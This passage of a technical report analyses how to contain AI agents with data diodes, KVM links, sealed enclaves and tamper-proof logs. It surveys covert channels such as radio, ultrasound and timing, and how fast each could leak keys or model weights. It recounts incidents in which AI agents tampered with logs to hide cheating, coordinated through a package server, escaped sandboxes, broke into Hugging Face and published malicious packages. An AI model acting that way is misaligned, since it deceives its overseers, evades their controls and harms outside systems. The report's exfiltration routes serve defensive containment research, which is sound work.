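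| Export-only feed from a protected network | Readings and reports out to the agent | The protected network, from tampering | Leak the data or give bad advice | Someone connects the agent's output to the protected network |
| Outgoing log | Records of the agent's activity | Records already in the store, from alteration | Everything it could do before | The agent takes over the machine that writes the records |

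### A target with no network

Suppose a company wants an agent to enter invoices in an old accounting program. The company runs the program on a target machine with no network connection, and staff load the day's invoices from a disc. The control machine operates the target over an input-only KVM link. Any malware in an invoice has no network through which to spread or send data. If the agent deletes the wrong records, the damage stays on one computer, which the company can restore from a backup.

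The accounts have much less protection from outsiders. Most control machines need the internet to reach the model, so the target's screenshots go to the model's provider. A company that wants to keep its accounts in the building has to run the model there too. The agent must also have no other tools. If its software can run commands on the control machine, the agent can use that machine's network connection and bypass the KVM link.

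Connecting the target to the internet removes most of the containment. Anthropic found that in one of the tests at Irregular, Claude Mythos 5 looked for a free phone number, tried to get money to pay for one, and finally found an email provider that would let it sign up. It used that email address to open the account from which it published its malicious package. A person could do all of this with a browser, a keyboard and a mouse, so a KVM link would have carried every step. The keyboard's low speed would not have helped much, because a program running on the target can use the target's full connection.

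Even then, the KVM link protects the control machine and the credentials on it from malware on the target. That helps the agent's owner, but not outsiders the agent might attack.

### A sealed enclave

An enclave is a group of computers behind a single boundary. In this arrangement, the agent and its target share an ordinary network inside the enclave, so the agent can use a command line and write scripts at full speed. A diode lets in approved software and data. The model must also run inside the enclave, because the diode blocks outgoing requests to an outside provider.

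As early as 2017, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* listed physical isolation among its methods. It described the likely setup as a cluster of machines in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. Each machine would run an untrusted AI program alongside a trusted program that enforced the limits. The guidelines recommended combining several kinds of isolation and identified graphics drivers as a particular danger because they are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware.

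A much more detailed proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI laboratories to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes an air-gapped network for developing and running a laboratory's most important models. Incoming data waits in a physically separate staging area until automated screening passes it, and people review what the screening flags. Inside the network, smaller "Weight Enclaves" hold the computers with direct access to the model's weights. Experiments that AI models design and run take place outside these enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines.

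The draft does not make the Weight Enclaves one-way. Answers have to come out, so hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the cap is one megabit per second. Sending out the weights would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 93\ \text{days}.$$

The same link could carry 125,000 characters of text a second, which is plenty for answers, but it could also carry a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a millisecond. A cap therefore protects only secrets that are much larger than the normal output, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave. Their draft, version 0.1, does not include measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, but they expect later versions to.

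Neither a cap nor a diode protects the machines inside an enclave from each other. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, observes that AI training clusters carry extremely heavy internal traffic, which makes network segmentation and traffic inspection less useful. An agent that breaks out of its machine in such a cluster could reach many others before anyone noticed. An enclave that contains little besides one target limits the damage an escaped agent can do.

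### An export-only feed

A power station can send its sensor readings through an outward diode to an office network, where an agent looks for signs of wear. This follows the Biba rule, because the agent can't send anything to the station through the diode. The arrangement suits analysis better than computer use, since the agent can study the equipment but not operate it.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other bodies, contains an example that would fit. A fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. With that much warning, a person can read the prediction and schedule the repair, so the AI needs no connection to the generator's controls. The main risk in the example is that staff replace equipment too early.

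People can still carry the agent's mistakes back into the station. An operator who enters every setting the agent recommends becomes a return path, although a slow one who can refuse. CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. It also warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

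The feed does not keep the data secret. CISA points out that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan more precise sabotage, and that network diagrams and safety documentation stay useful to them for a long time. The station should therefore export only the data required for the analysis. For example, it can leave out the diagrams if the analysis uses only vibration and temperature readings.

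### Logs that the agent cannot alter

OpenAI found that models in its hacking tests had tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. A diode between the machine that writes the logs and the store that keeps them would physically prevent the agent from deleting records that had already crossed.

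The store would still accept false records. If the agent controls the machine that writes the log, it can leave out an action or invent one, so the recorder has to be somewhere the agent cannot alter it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) records messages on the connection between the agent and the model, because the evidence should come from a point that neither the agent nor an attacker controls. With a KVM link, a designer could put a separate recorder on the input and video cables. It would capture what the agent typed and saw, even if malware had taken over the control machine.

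*Airlock* (2026) pursues the same goal without a second computer. It puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host's operating system. The design is meant to preserve the logs and the supervisor's rules even if the agent takes over its sandbox and the host. It depends on the processor, its firmware and a small amount of software, whereas a diode needs none of these to keep data flowing one way. But unlike a store behind a diode, which can only record an action, Airlock's supervisor can also block it.

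The log store cannot request missing records through a diode, so the recorder should number every entry to make gaps visible. If a monitor on the far side detects an attack, it cannot send a stop command back through the diode, so somebody has to cut the power or use another connection. Someone also has to watch the log. OpenAI had warning signs more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a tamper-proof copy of those signs would not have helped unless someone had acted on it.

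### Why two one-way links make a loop

An agent that operates a computer has to send it actions and get the results back to choose the next ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses. Owl Cyber Defense's *Unpacking Cross-Domain Technology* states that AI-driven operations need data to move in both directions, though Owl sells products that move data this way.

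Two opposed one-way links meet that need, but together they lose the guarantee that each has alone. Let $S(X)$ be the secrecy level of machine $X$. The Bell–LaPadula rule lets data flow from $X$ to $Y$ only if $S(X) \le S(Y)$. For a control machine $C$ and a target $T$, the two links require

$$S(C) \le S(T) \quad \text{(keystrokes)}, \qquad S(T) \le S(C) \quad \text{(picture)}.$$

Both hold only if $S(C) = S(T)$, so the rule permits the loop only when neither machine holds data that must be kept secret from the other. The Biba rule reverses the inequality, letting data flow only to a machine of equal or lower integrity, so neither machine in the loop can be more trustworthy than the other. Adding machines to the loop does not remove the constraint. If data can travel from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ and back to $A$, then $S(A) \le S(B) \le S(C) \le S(A)$, so all three levels must be equal.

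When an agent operates the payroll computer over a KVM link, a salary can travel from a file to the screen, then to the control machine, and from there to the internet. A malicious instruction in an employee's record can reach the agent in the same screen image and lead it to send keystrokes that change someone's pay. The loop fails to protect either secrecy or integrity, even though every signal travels in its permitted direction.

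The NIST catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, allows exceptions through "trustworthy regrading mechanisms". These change the security level of a piece of data, as a reviewer does when releasing a secret document. For an agent, such a mechanism would have to decide whether each screenshot was safe to release, and no simple guard can do that reliably.

Together, the two links form a two-way channel that is narrow, because a keyboard carries far less data than a network cable. The channel is also typed, meaning that every message has a fixed form, such as a key press, a mouse event or a picture. Everything the two machines exchange can be recorded because it passes through one pair of cables.

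These properties rule out many attacks, though they guarantee neither secrecy nor integrity. OpenAI's agents got through the package server by sending it requests its designers had not intended. A target that can send only a picture cannot send such requests to the control machine. An attacker on the target has to exploit the hardware and software that handle the image, or use the image's content to manipulate the model's behavior.

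Software can create a similar channel. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents in which a gateway sits between each agent and the outside world. The agent cannot open network connections and can only send structured messages, such as a request to fetch a file or upload a result. The gateway keeps the passwords and keys, checks outgoing content, and controls the size and timing of messages to leave less room for covert channels. The effects of these messages are easier to judge than those of keystrokes sent over a KVM link, because each message has a stated purpose. However, a KVM link has a simpler boundary. The gateway has to handle complicated network protocols, and a flaw in that code could breach the boundary.

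### Would diodes have stopped the OpenAI incident?

Dutta makes a much stronger claim for diodes in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, writing that an architecture based on them would have blocked the breakout "at every stage". Dutta is a senior product marketing manager at OPSWAT, and the article promotes two of the company's diode products. It compares designs but reports no test.

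The proposed design is a sealed enclave in which a package server receives approved software through a diode and the agents have no physical route out. The table compares this design with a plain air gap at the main stages of the incident. With the air gap, staff fill the package server in advance and then disconnect it.

| Stage | Would the sealed enclave have stopped it? | Would a plain air gap have done the same? |
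|---|---|---|
| Agents leave each other messages on the package server | No. The server is inside the enclave with them. | Yes, it would also have failed. |
| Agents reach the internet through the server | Yes. The server cannot send anything out. | Yes |
| Agents find exposed credentials and break into Hugging Face | Yes, because they cannot reach the internet. | Yes |
| Agents take over a research cluster at OpenAI | No, if the cluster is in the same enclave. | Yes, it would also have failed. |
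| Staff overlook the early warnings | No | Yes, it would also have failed. |

Dutta is right about the most important stage. If the server had been physically unable to send requests, a flaw in its software could not have given the agents internet access, and Hugging Face would have been safe from them. But "every stage" is an overstatement, because Dutta's timeline begins on 9 July, after the agents had spent weeks exchanging messages. Stopping those messages would have required a server that agents could read from but not write to. Such a server would also have prevented the agents from replacing a trusted software image in its cache with their own, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement.

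It is less clear whether one-way links would have stopped the attack on OpenAI's own cluster. On 19 July the agents adapted a published exploit for the Linux kernel. Without internet access they would have had to write their own, which would have been harder but perhaps still possible. After taking over the cluster, they created network equipment in OpenAI's cloud account that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A physical boundary would have prevented that exposure, because software cannot add a cable. But OpenAI's sandboxes run in the cloud, and a customer who rents cloud machines cannot simply install a diode around them, so the tests would have had to move to dedicated hardware.

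Dutta also claims that a diode would have protected the "golden copy", the authoritative version of sensitive data such as the test's solutions. The owner would keep it in a separate zone and send only approved copies to the agents. But the agents looked for solutions on Hugging Face's servers, where only Hugging Face could have installed a diode. Hugging Face needs traffic in both directions because it accepts files from the public and sends files back. The agents got in partly by uploading a dataset that its servers then processed, and receiving such uploads is a normal part of its business.

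A plain air gap matches the diode at every stage. The diode is easier to maintain, because new packages can arrive continuously and nobody has to bring in a drive that might carry something back out. For a test that lasts a few days, a server filled with packages in advance may be enough. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a similar experiment that used software isolation. Before starting the agents, the researchers switched their web cache to offline mode and blocked outbound traffic, with a hypervisor as the main boundary.

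A sealed test needs careful preparation whichever method it uses. If staff forget to load a file that a task needs, the task becomes impossible, and impossible tasks led OpenAI's agents to probe their surroundings.

### How the results would have left

Dutta does not explain how OpenAI would have got its scores out of an enclave with no way out. A person could copy them onto paper, since ExploitGym has 898 tasks and a pass or fail for each takes only 898 bits, or about 112 bytes. In Lampson's terms, the scores are a legitimate channel, like the bill for a computing service. They could carry at most 898 bits of hidden data, enough for three 256-bit keys but far too little for a private code repository.

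A laboratory needs transcripts as well as scores so that it can see how its models behaved. Anthropic found the incidents at Irregular by reading transcripts, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic's wider search covered roughly 481 million of them, too many to copy by hand. OpenAI also needs transcripts while a test is still running, to monitor its models' reasoning.

One solution is to place two diodes in series. The first brings packages into the enclave, and the second carries answers and transcripts from the enclave to a review network that has no other connection. Neither diode lets data flow back, so the design can satisfy the Bell–LaPadula rule if the review network is at least as secret as the enclave. The grader could also sit in the review network, where the agents could send it misleading answers but could not see how it reacted. The remaining exception to the one-way flow is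 the person who carries the scores out.

This works for an evaluation because the agent does not need to receive its score. In reinforcement learning, the score must return to the model as a reward, so the chain becomes a loop. The message board at OpenAI first appeared during training, so sealing only the final tests would not have prevented that.

### Calls for air-gapped testing

After the incident, several outside experts called for air gaps, though not specifically for diodes. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture: "Air-gapping now kind of isn't optional anymore". Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl agreed that developers should "definitely" consider it. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology said the industry needs a safe place to test such models,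 and offered his company's test centre. All three work for companies that sell security services.

Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, has no such product to sell. She told TechCrunch that anyone building these models should do it "on an air-gapped network", as Red Sky Alliance's *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?* reports. Her recommendation covers both building and testing the models. According to ZURB, a design company that summarised the TechCrunch article, she thinks companies will not pay for such isolation "until they're forced to".

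Other specialists emphasize different points. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI's mistake was to judge the model's intent only once, at the start of the test. He wants a new assessment, including of whether the task should continue, whenever an agent gains a capability during a long task. The security company Rapid7 recommends isolation that is "layered and monitored rather than assumed", and counts package servers as part of the boundary. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, warned Axios about the "blast radius" of letting a model loose on the internet, but did not call for an air gap.

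None of them argues against air gaps. Anthropic comes closest when it asks how to weigh the realism of testing with internet access against the risk. A sealed copy of the internet may not show how a model behaves on a real company's website. But the same incidents show that a model can treat real systems as part of an exercise, so a live connection does not guarantee realistic behaviour either.

No AI laboratory or government institute appears to have publicly reported using one-way hardware to contain an agent in any of the four arrangements. Bigham's HIDAgent uses the most similar equipment, but it is a research toolkit for operating ordinary devices, not a containment system. The SL5 standard is a proposal. Its acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a disclaimer that being listed does not imply endorsement. Alspach asked OpenAI whether it was considering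 air gaps for future tests, but the plan OpenAI published four weeks later relies on virtual machines and layered network controls instead. OpenAI has also promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other laboratories to agree on safer ways of running high-risk evaluations. Some laboratories may already use stricter arrangements that they keep confidential, but without published results, outsiders cannot judge how well these work.

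## Covert and side channels that one-way hardware leaves open

A data diode controls data flow on one cable, but the computers at its two ends also give off radio waves, light, sound and heat, and draw a varying current from the mains. A program can deliberately change most of these, for instance by alternating between heavy and light processor load. If a nearby device can measure the changes, the program can send it data without passing anything through the diode.

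Covert and side channels matter most for a sealed enclave, which should let nothing out. They matter less for a target that an agent operates over a KVM link, because the video cable already carries about 3 Gbit/s to the control machine. An attacker who can read the agent's screenshots can get data from them without using a radio channel.

In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a screen from its stray radio waves. This side channel requires no malware. Most research since has concerned covert channels, where the attacker already has a program running on the isolated computer. Getting the program onto that computer is usually the hard part, but an agent that can run code inside an enclave is there from the start.

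### How signal and noise limit the rate

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which any channel can carry data through random noise:

$$C = B \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

$C$ is the capacity in bits per second. $B$ is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency range available to the sender. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal power divided by the noise power at the receiver. Engineers often give it in decibels (dB), where each increase of 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten.

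The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, applies the formula to a power cable in its survey *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). Filters remove high frequencies but typically leave a range of several kilohertz. With a bandwidth of 10 kHz, the ceiling depends on the signal as follows:

| Signal compared with noise | SNR in dB | Maximum rate |
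|---|---|---|
| 100 times as strong | 20 | 66,600 bit/s |
| Equally strong | 0 | 10,000 bit/s |
| One hundredth as strong | −20 | 144 bit/s |

Weakening a strong signal a hundredfold cuts the rate only to about a seventh, but weakening it another hundredfold cuts the remaining rate to about a seventieth. Modest shielding therefore does little against a strong signal, and further shielding reduces the rate much more once the signal is below the noise.

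A defender can lower the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by weakening the signal with shielding or strengthening the noise with a jammer, and the two are equivalent in the formula. MIRI calculates that limiting a 1 GHz radio band to 1 kbit/s requires an SNR of −62 dB, meaning the signal is more than a million times weaker than the noise. Some existing metal enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion.

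Some media are slow whatever the attacker does, because their bandwidth is low. A computer takes minutes to warm up and cool down, so heat can carry very few changes an hour. The formula gives the maximum rate, which real equipment never reaches.

### Leaks that need only software

In the results below, the sender is an ordinary computer running malicious software. Each channel also needs a receiver, and the table lists any hardware an attacker would have to add.

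| Channel | Rate | Distance | Added hardware | Countermeasure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips | 300 kbit/s, or 100 kbit/s through a concrete wall | About 3 m from a computer in a metal case | Radio receiver | Metal enclosure | MIRI |
| Radio from a video cable | 21 kbit/s | 40 m, or 87.5 m at a lower rate | None if a suitable receiver is already nearby | Metal enclosure, distance | Sun and colleagues |
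| Current in power lines | 10 or 1,000 bit/s | Along the wiring | Current sensor | Power-line filter | Choi and colleagues |
| Keyboard lights | Hundreds of bit/s | Line of sight | Optical sensor | Cover or remove the lights | Guri |
| Ultrasound between speakers | 10–166 bit/s | Several metres | None if another computer has speakers or headphones | Remove speakers | Choi and colleagues, Guri |
| Magnetic field of the processor | 40 bit/s | 1.5 m, through a metal cage | Magnetic sensor | Distance | MIRI |
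| Heat | 1–8 bits per hour | Neighbouring computers | None | Move the computers apart | Choi and colleagues |

Several of these figures come from surveys and comparisons by MIRI, Guri (*Mind The Gap*, 2024), and Choi, Jung and Yoon (*SPECTER*, 2026). The experiments behind them used different equipment and different standards for a successful transfer, so the table shows orders of magnitude, not a ranking.

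The video cable deserves the most attention because a KVM link always has one. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that malware can control what the computer displays so that the cable emits signals in the LoRa format. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio standard for devices such as environmental sensors, and an ordinary LoRa receiver accepts the cable's signals as normal messages. In an office, the fastest setting delivered 21 kbit/s from an HDMI cable to a receiver 40 metres away. Outdoors, a slower setting reached 87.5 metres. The signal also passed through a 30-centimetre concrete wall.

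Every cable that Sun and colleagues tested leaked despite its metal shielding. The manufacturer of the cable or monitor made little difference, but the type of cable could matter. In one of the two frequency bands tested, the signal from an HDMI cable reached 87.5 metres outdoors, compared with 39.5 metres for VGA, an older type. Sun and colleagues also doubt that jamming is practical, because it would disrupt legitimate LoRa devices and other equipment on the same frequencies, including medical radios. MIRI proposes putting the jammer inside a metal enclosure with the computers, so that the enclosure contains both the noise and the signal.

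If the video cable leads to a monitor, an attacker can hide a transmission by first turning the monitor off, using control commands that a certified KVM switch blocks. In an agent's link, the cable normally ends in a video converter instead, so the unusual images used for the transmission would reach the control machine. Software there could raise an alarm if it examined every frame. Checking only the agent's own screenshots would probably miss the images, since a kilobit takes less than a second to send.

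A steel enclosure one millimetre thick easily blocks the radio signals from memory chips, but they can leak through the openings that working computers need for air, power and data cables. Slowly changing magnetic fields also pass through the metal itself, but their low frequency limits the bandwidth, so the measured rate is only 40 bit/s.

Guri warns that ordinary electronics cause many false alarms when defenders monitor for suspicious signals, and that malware with high privileges can bypass monitoring software on the computer it controls. Measures that don't depend on that computer, such as distance and the removal of speakers, are more reliable. Removing the speakers doesn't prevent all leaks through sound, though, because researchers have also sent data through the noise of fans and hard drives.

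### Leaks that need planted equipment

Rates rise sharply when somebody can hide purpose-built transmitters and receivers.

| Channel | Rate | Distance | Added hardware | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound through steel | 17 Mbit/s | 63.5 mm | Transducers fixed to the metal | Air gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Ultrasound through air | 800 kbit/s, or 180 kbit/s farther away | 0.7 m, or 6 m | Ultrasonic transducers | Inspection, metal sheets, air ducts with sharp bends |
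| Ultrasound through steel and fluid | 19.2 kbit/s | 100 mm of fluid between two plates | Transducers fixed to the metal | A break in the column of cooling water |

All three come from MIRI's survey, which also notes that power-line modems sold to extend home networks carry several megabits per second. A hidden optical fibre could carry far more than any of these.

An AI agent can't attach a transducer to a server rack. It would need a human accomplice or a supplier who had tampered with the hardware before delivery. The results that depend on planted equipment therefore matter when the threat is a hostile government or a dishonest owner. For an agent acting alone, the relevant results are those that use only software.

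### Leaks over the auxiliary lines of a KVM link

Certified switches block or filter most of the extra lines in keyboard and display cables, but researchers have measured few leaks over those lines. The keyboard lights are one example. A certified switch may still display these lights on its own case, so a builder should cover them.

The closest other result is a program by Choi and colleagues that represents ones and zeros by switching a USB device on and off or changing its power-saving state. None of the stolen data travels as USB data, so software that inspects USB traffic would not find it. The receiver can be a phone charging from the computer, a person or camera watching the device, or a radio antenna.

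Transmission was slow and depended heavily on the equipment. A phone received 0.2 to 0.25 bit/s. On a Windows laptop, watching a mouse's light gave 1 bit/s, and a webcam and a USB hub gave 0.25 bit/s each. A keyboard gave no usable signal, and on a desktop running Ubuntu none of the five peripherals worked. The radio method worked only with the antenna touching the cable. Choi and colleagues measured no error rates and did not test KVM hardware.

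The program also needs administrator rights, and the user may notice that the mouse keeps turning off. Choi and colleagues suggest logging repeated state changes on the same device, limiting which software can make them, and keeping personal phones away from sensitive computers. A list of approved devices would not help, because the channel works with an ordinary mouse.

No published study appears to have measured a leak over the display identification lines. Because their capacity is unknown, there is good reason to follow the standard and block writes to them.

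### Acknowledgements and the pump

Timing can carry data even when the content of every message is harmless. This becomes a problem when a designer adds acknowledgements to make a one-way link reliable, because the acknowledgements travel in the reverse direction.

Suppose an office computer sends files to a secret one, which can send back only a fixed acknowledgement. Malware on the secret computer can leak data by acknowledging each message quickly or slowly, while a partner program on the office computer measures the delay. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) calculates that this channel can leak up to 1,000 bit/s if the fastest possible acknowledgement takes one millisecond.

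Kang and Moskowitz worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their "pump" is a trusted device that sits between the two computers.

1. The office computer sends a message to the pump, which stores it in a buffer. The pump then sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay.
2. The pump passes the message to the secret computer and waits for that computer's acknowledgement. If none comes, it sends the message again.
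3. The pump keeps a running average of how long the secret computer has recently taken to respond. It adjusts its random delays so that the office computer sends at about the same average pace.

Matching speeds in step 3 keeps the buffer from filling up. When the buffer is full, the pump can't accept a new message until the secret computer takes an old one, so the secret computer again controls exactly how long the office computer waits. The random delays have no fixed maximum because, if they did, any longer wait would be an unmistakable signal.

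The secret computer can still influence the average, but only by changing its behaviour over many messages. Kang and Moskowitz conclude that the pump cuts the worst-case leak to less than $1/n$ of the original, where $n$ is the number of messages the buffer can hold, provided the average covers at least $n$ messages. In the example above, a buffer of 1,000 messages would cut the leak from 1,000 bit/s to less than 1 bit/s.

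That bound is less certain than it looks. Kang and Moskowitz derived it by considering three strategies malware might use. For the third, in which the malware signals only through the average, they said a full analysis was complicated but they felt the bound still held. Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, call the pump "very hard to analyze".

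The pump gives up perfect secrecy to deliver messages reliably. It also needs trusted software, and an acknowledgement means only that the pump has stored the message, not that the secret computer has it. Kang and Moskowitz expect almost no loss of performance when there is no malware, whereas *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) notes that the delays slow down honest users. They can both be right, because individual acknowledgements may come late even though the average pace matches what the secret computer can handle.

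Ogurtsov and colleagues proposed a version with an exact limit on leakage, the Quantized Pump. Every $T$ seconds it sends one bit back to the sending side, which raises or lowers its speed by a fixed step $R$ accordingly. The malware can therefore leak at most $1/T$ bits per second, however it behaves.

The cost is a large buffer, since the sender can react only slowly when the receiver falls behind. If the maximum speed is $L$, the buffer must hold up to

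$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{L}{R}+1\right) L\,T.$$

With a maximum speed of 1 megabyte per second, steps of 10 kilobytes per second and one bit every second, the buffer must hold about 50 megabytes. A variant that drops the speed to zero whenever the receiver falls behind needs a buffer of only 1 megabyte, but its throughput is 45% of an ordinary buffered link's.

A simpler defence is to release messages only at fixed moments. *Covert Channels over Network Traffic* (Prendergast, 2017), a review from Australia's defence research organisation, gives the example of a clock that ticks every 10 milliseconds. Each tick can carry at most one bit through the presence or absence of a message, so the timing channel is limited to 100 bit/s. Without the clock, the same traffic could carry about 332 bit/s. The drawback is that a message arriving just after a tick has to wait for the next one.

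This would suit an agent's keystrokes, because a 10-millisecond delay is trivial for an agent that waits seconds between screenshots. It limits only data hidden in the timing, and the agent can still send data through the keys it types.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same idea to a whole data centre. They propose a gateway that holds all outgoing traffic and releases it on a fixed schedule, and they estimate what could still leak from a cluster of 200,000 AI chips. An owner who disguised signals as hardware failures could send about one kilobit a day. Hidden choices in the wording of the models' answers could carry far more, about 0.1 bit for each token (a word or part of a word). At full load that adds up to

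$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000\ \text{tokens per second} \times 0.1\ \text{bits} = 40\ \text{Mbit/s}.$$

These are worst-case estimates for a design that nobody has built, but they suggest that the permitted output in a busy data centre can hide more data than most physical channels carry. Cankaya and colleagues consider trying to stop every bit "likely futile".

### What an attacker can steal at a given rate

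How much a leak matters depends on the size of the secret. The table compares a 256-bit encryption key with the 70 gigabytes of weights in a model that has 70 billion one-byte parameters.

| Rate | Example | Time for the key | Time for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per hour | Heat | 32 hours | 8 million years |
| 1 bit/s | USB power control | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 18,000 years |
| 5 kbit/s | A limit like the one MIRI proposes | 0.05 seconds | 3.5 years |
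| 21.6 kbit/s | Video cable | 0.01 seconds | 10 months |
| 300 kbit/s | Memory chips, at very short range | Under 1 millisecond | 22 days |
| 17 Mbit/s | Planted ultrasonic transducers | 15 microseconds | 9 hours |

The calculation for 5 kbit/s is

$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{5{,}000\ \text{bits per second}} = 1.12 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3.5\ \text{years}.$$

These times assume the channel runs continuously and without errors. A real transfer of the weights would take longer, giving the owner months to notice it or replace the model.

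Any rate limit, such as the SL5 draft's cap on outgoing data, protects bulk data but does almost nothing for small secrets. Once malware can read a key, no practical limit would keep it safe for long, and even a heat-based channel could leak it over a long weekend. If an attacker already has an encrypted copy of the weights, stealing the key is as good as stealing the weights. Passwords and keys therefore need other protection, such as keeping them out of the enclave or replacing them often enough that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

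### MIRI's plan for a monitored data centre

In a survey published on 29 May 2026, MIRI examines whether the owner of a data centre could get data past monitoring devices on its network cables by some other physical route. MIRI assumes that countries have agreed to limit how they use AI chips, and that inspectors have installed the devices to check that the owner complies.

The owner in this scenario may be a government able to hide equipment inside servers. But it wants to appear honest, so it will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. This gives the inspectors an advantage that defenders seldom have, since the owner loses if it is caught even once.

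MIRI would tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, a rate it considers useless for most ways of splitting AI training between sites and nearly useless for secretly running a model across them. The proposed defences surround each group of eight server racks.

- A sheet-metal enclosure blocks radio signals, with its openings routed around sharp bends. Jammers inside add noise.
- Filters and further jamming limit what the power cables can carry.
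- Air gaps and soft mounts stop vibration from passing between racks. The cooling water falls through open air at one point, so that it can't carry sound out.
- Sensors listen for unexpected signals, and inspectors arrive unannounced to look for hidden hardware.

The inspectors can use sensors and jammers together because they control the jamming signal. They can subtract it from what the sensors pick up, or pause it without warning and listen. The owner can do neither, so the inspectors are likely to detect any signal strong enough to get through the noise.

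MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value of about $32 million. This excludes the cost of guards and inspectors. Taking ten racks apart for a thorough inspection could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. For the most demanding training clusters, converting every optical signal at the enclosure's edge could add several per cent more.

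The survey is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has built the design. Its author had trouble estimating the price of mass-produced power filters, but expects them to make up most of the cost. The author is also unsure whether dismantling servers would reliably expose the best-hidden equipment, and invites readers to find channels missing from the list. The design would need a prototype and a determined attempt to defeat it before anyone relied on it.

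Parts of it would transfer well to a sealed enclave for AI agents. The enclosure, filters and separation work the same way whoever is sending, and an agent is a weaker opponent than a government because it can't install hardware. The tolerance for leakage transfers less well. A leak of a few kilobits per second is acceptable when protecting a large model or a long computation, but it would let an agent send out a password in a fraction of a second, and catching the agent afterwards would not undo the leak.

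### Do attackers use these channels?

There are good reasons to doubt that physical channels are a practical threat. An attacker needs malware on the isolated computer, a receiver within range and somebody to collect the data. Most of the results come from laboratories, where the researchers controlled both ends. Real attackers have had easier methods. Guri cites a count by the security company ESET of more than 17 pieces of malware designed for air-gapped networks, the best known of which spread on USB drives. Edward Snowden also reportedly used portable storage to carry classified documents out of the US National Security Agency.

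Sun and colleagues accept that the need for a specialised receiver nearby has limited the real-world risk of earlier radio channels, but they argue that suitable receivers are now common. LoRa equipment is already installed around many buildings, and some of it belongs to third parties who let others use it. People also carry receivers. *SmartAttack* (2025) describes a channel from an isolated computer to a smartwatch. Visitors are less likely to leave a smartwatch at the door than a phone.

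Covert channels can also carry data into an isolated system, though most work on air gaps has concentrated on stopping data from getting out. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) reports that some embedded devices with no radio can pick up radio commands. An attacker could use this to direct malware already inside the system, and a diode that only lets data out would not prevent it.

The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful leak may leave no trace. An investigator can find a malware file on a USB drive, but can't recover a few seconds of radio from a video cable unless someone recorded the signal.

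The sceptics' best point about AI agents is that these channels need a receiver. An agent in a sealed enclave can't set up a listener outside, so it depends on an accomplice or a compromised device within range. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents used a physical channel or needed to, because ordinary network routes were open to them. A laboratory should close those routes first. Shielding becomes worth its cost when an enclave holds something that a skilled outsider would make the effort to intercept.

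## Attacks that travel in the permitted direction

One-way hardware controls the direction data travels but not its content. A prompt injection on a web page crosses the video cable in the permitted direction, as does a keystroke that deletes a folder on the keyboard cable. Attackers can therefore leave the hardware alone and mislead the agent, misuse its privileges on the target machine, or exploit the software, devices and people at either end of the link.

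### Prompt injection through the screen

Suppose an agent reads customer emails on a target machine over a KVM link, and one email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Even with the link working perfectly, the target displays the email, the video converter captures the picture, and the model reads the instruction along with everything else.

Giving an agent only screenshots excludes some injections. Software that reads a web page's code can pick up instructions that the page never displays, but a screenshot contains only what is on the screen, so attackers have to put their text or image where it will show.

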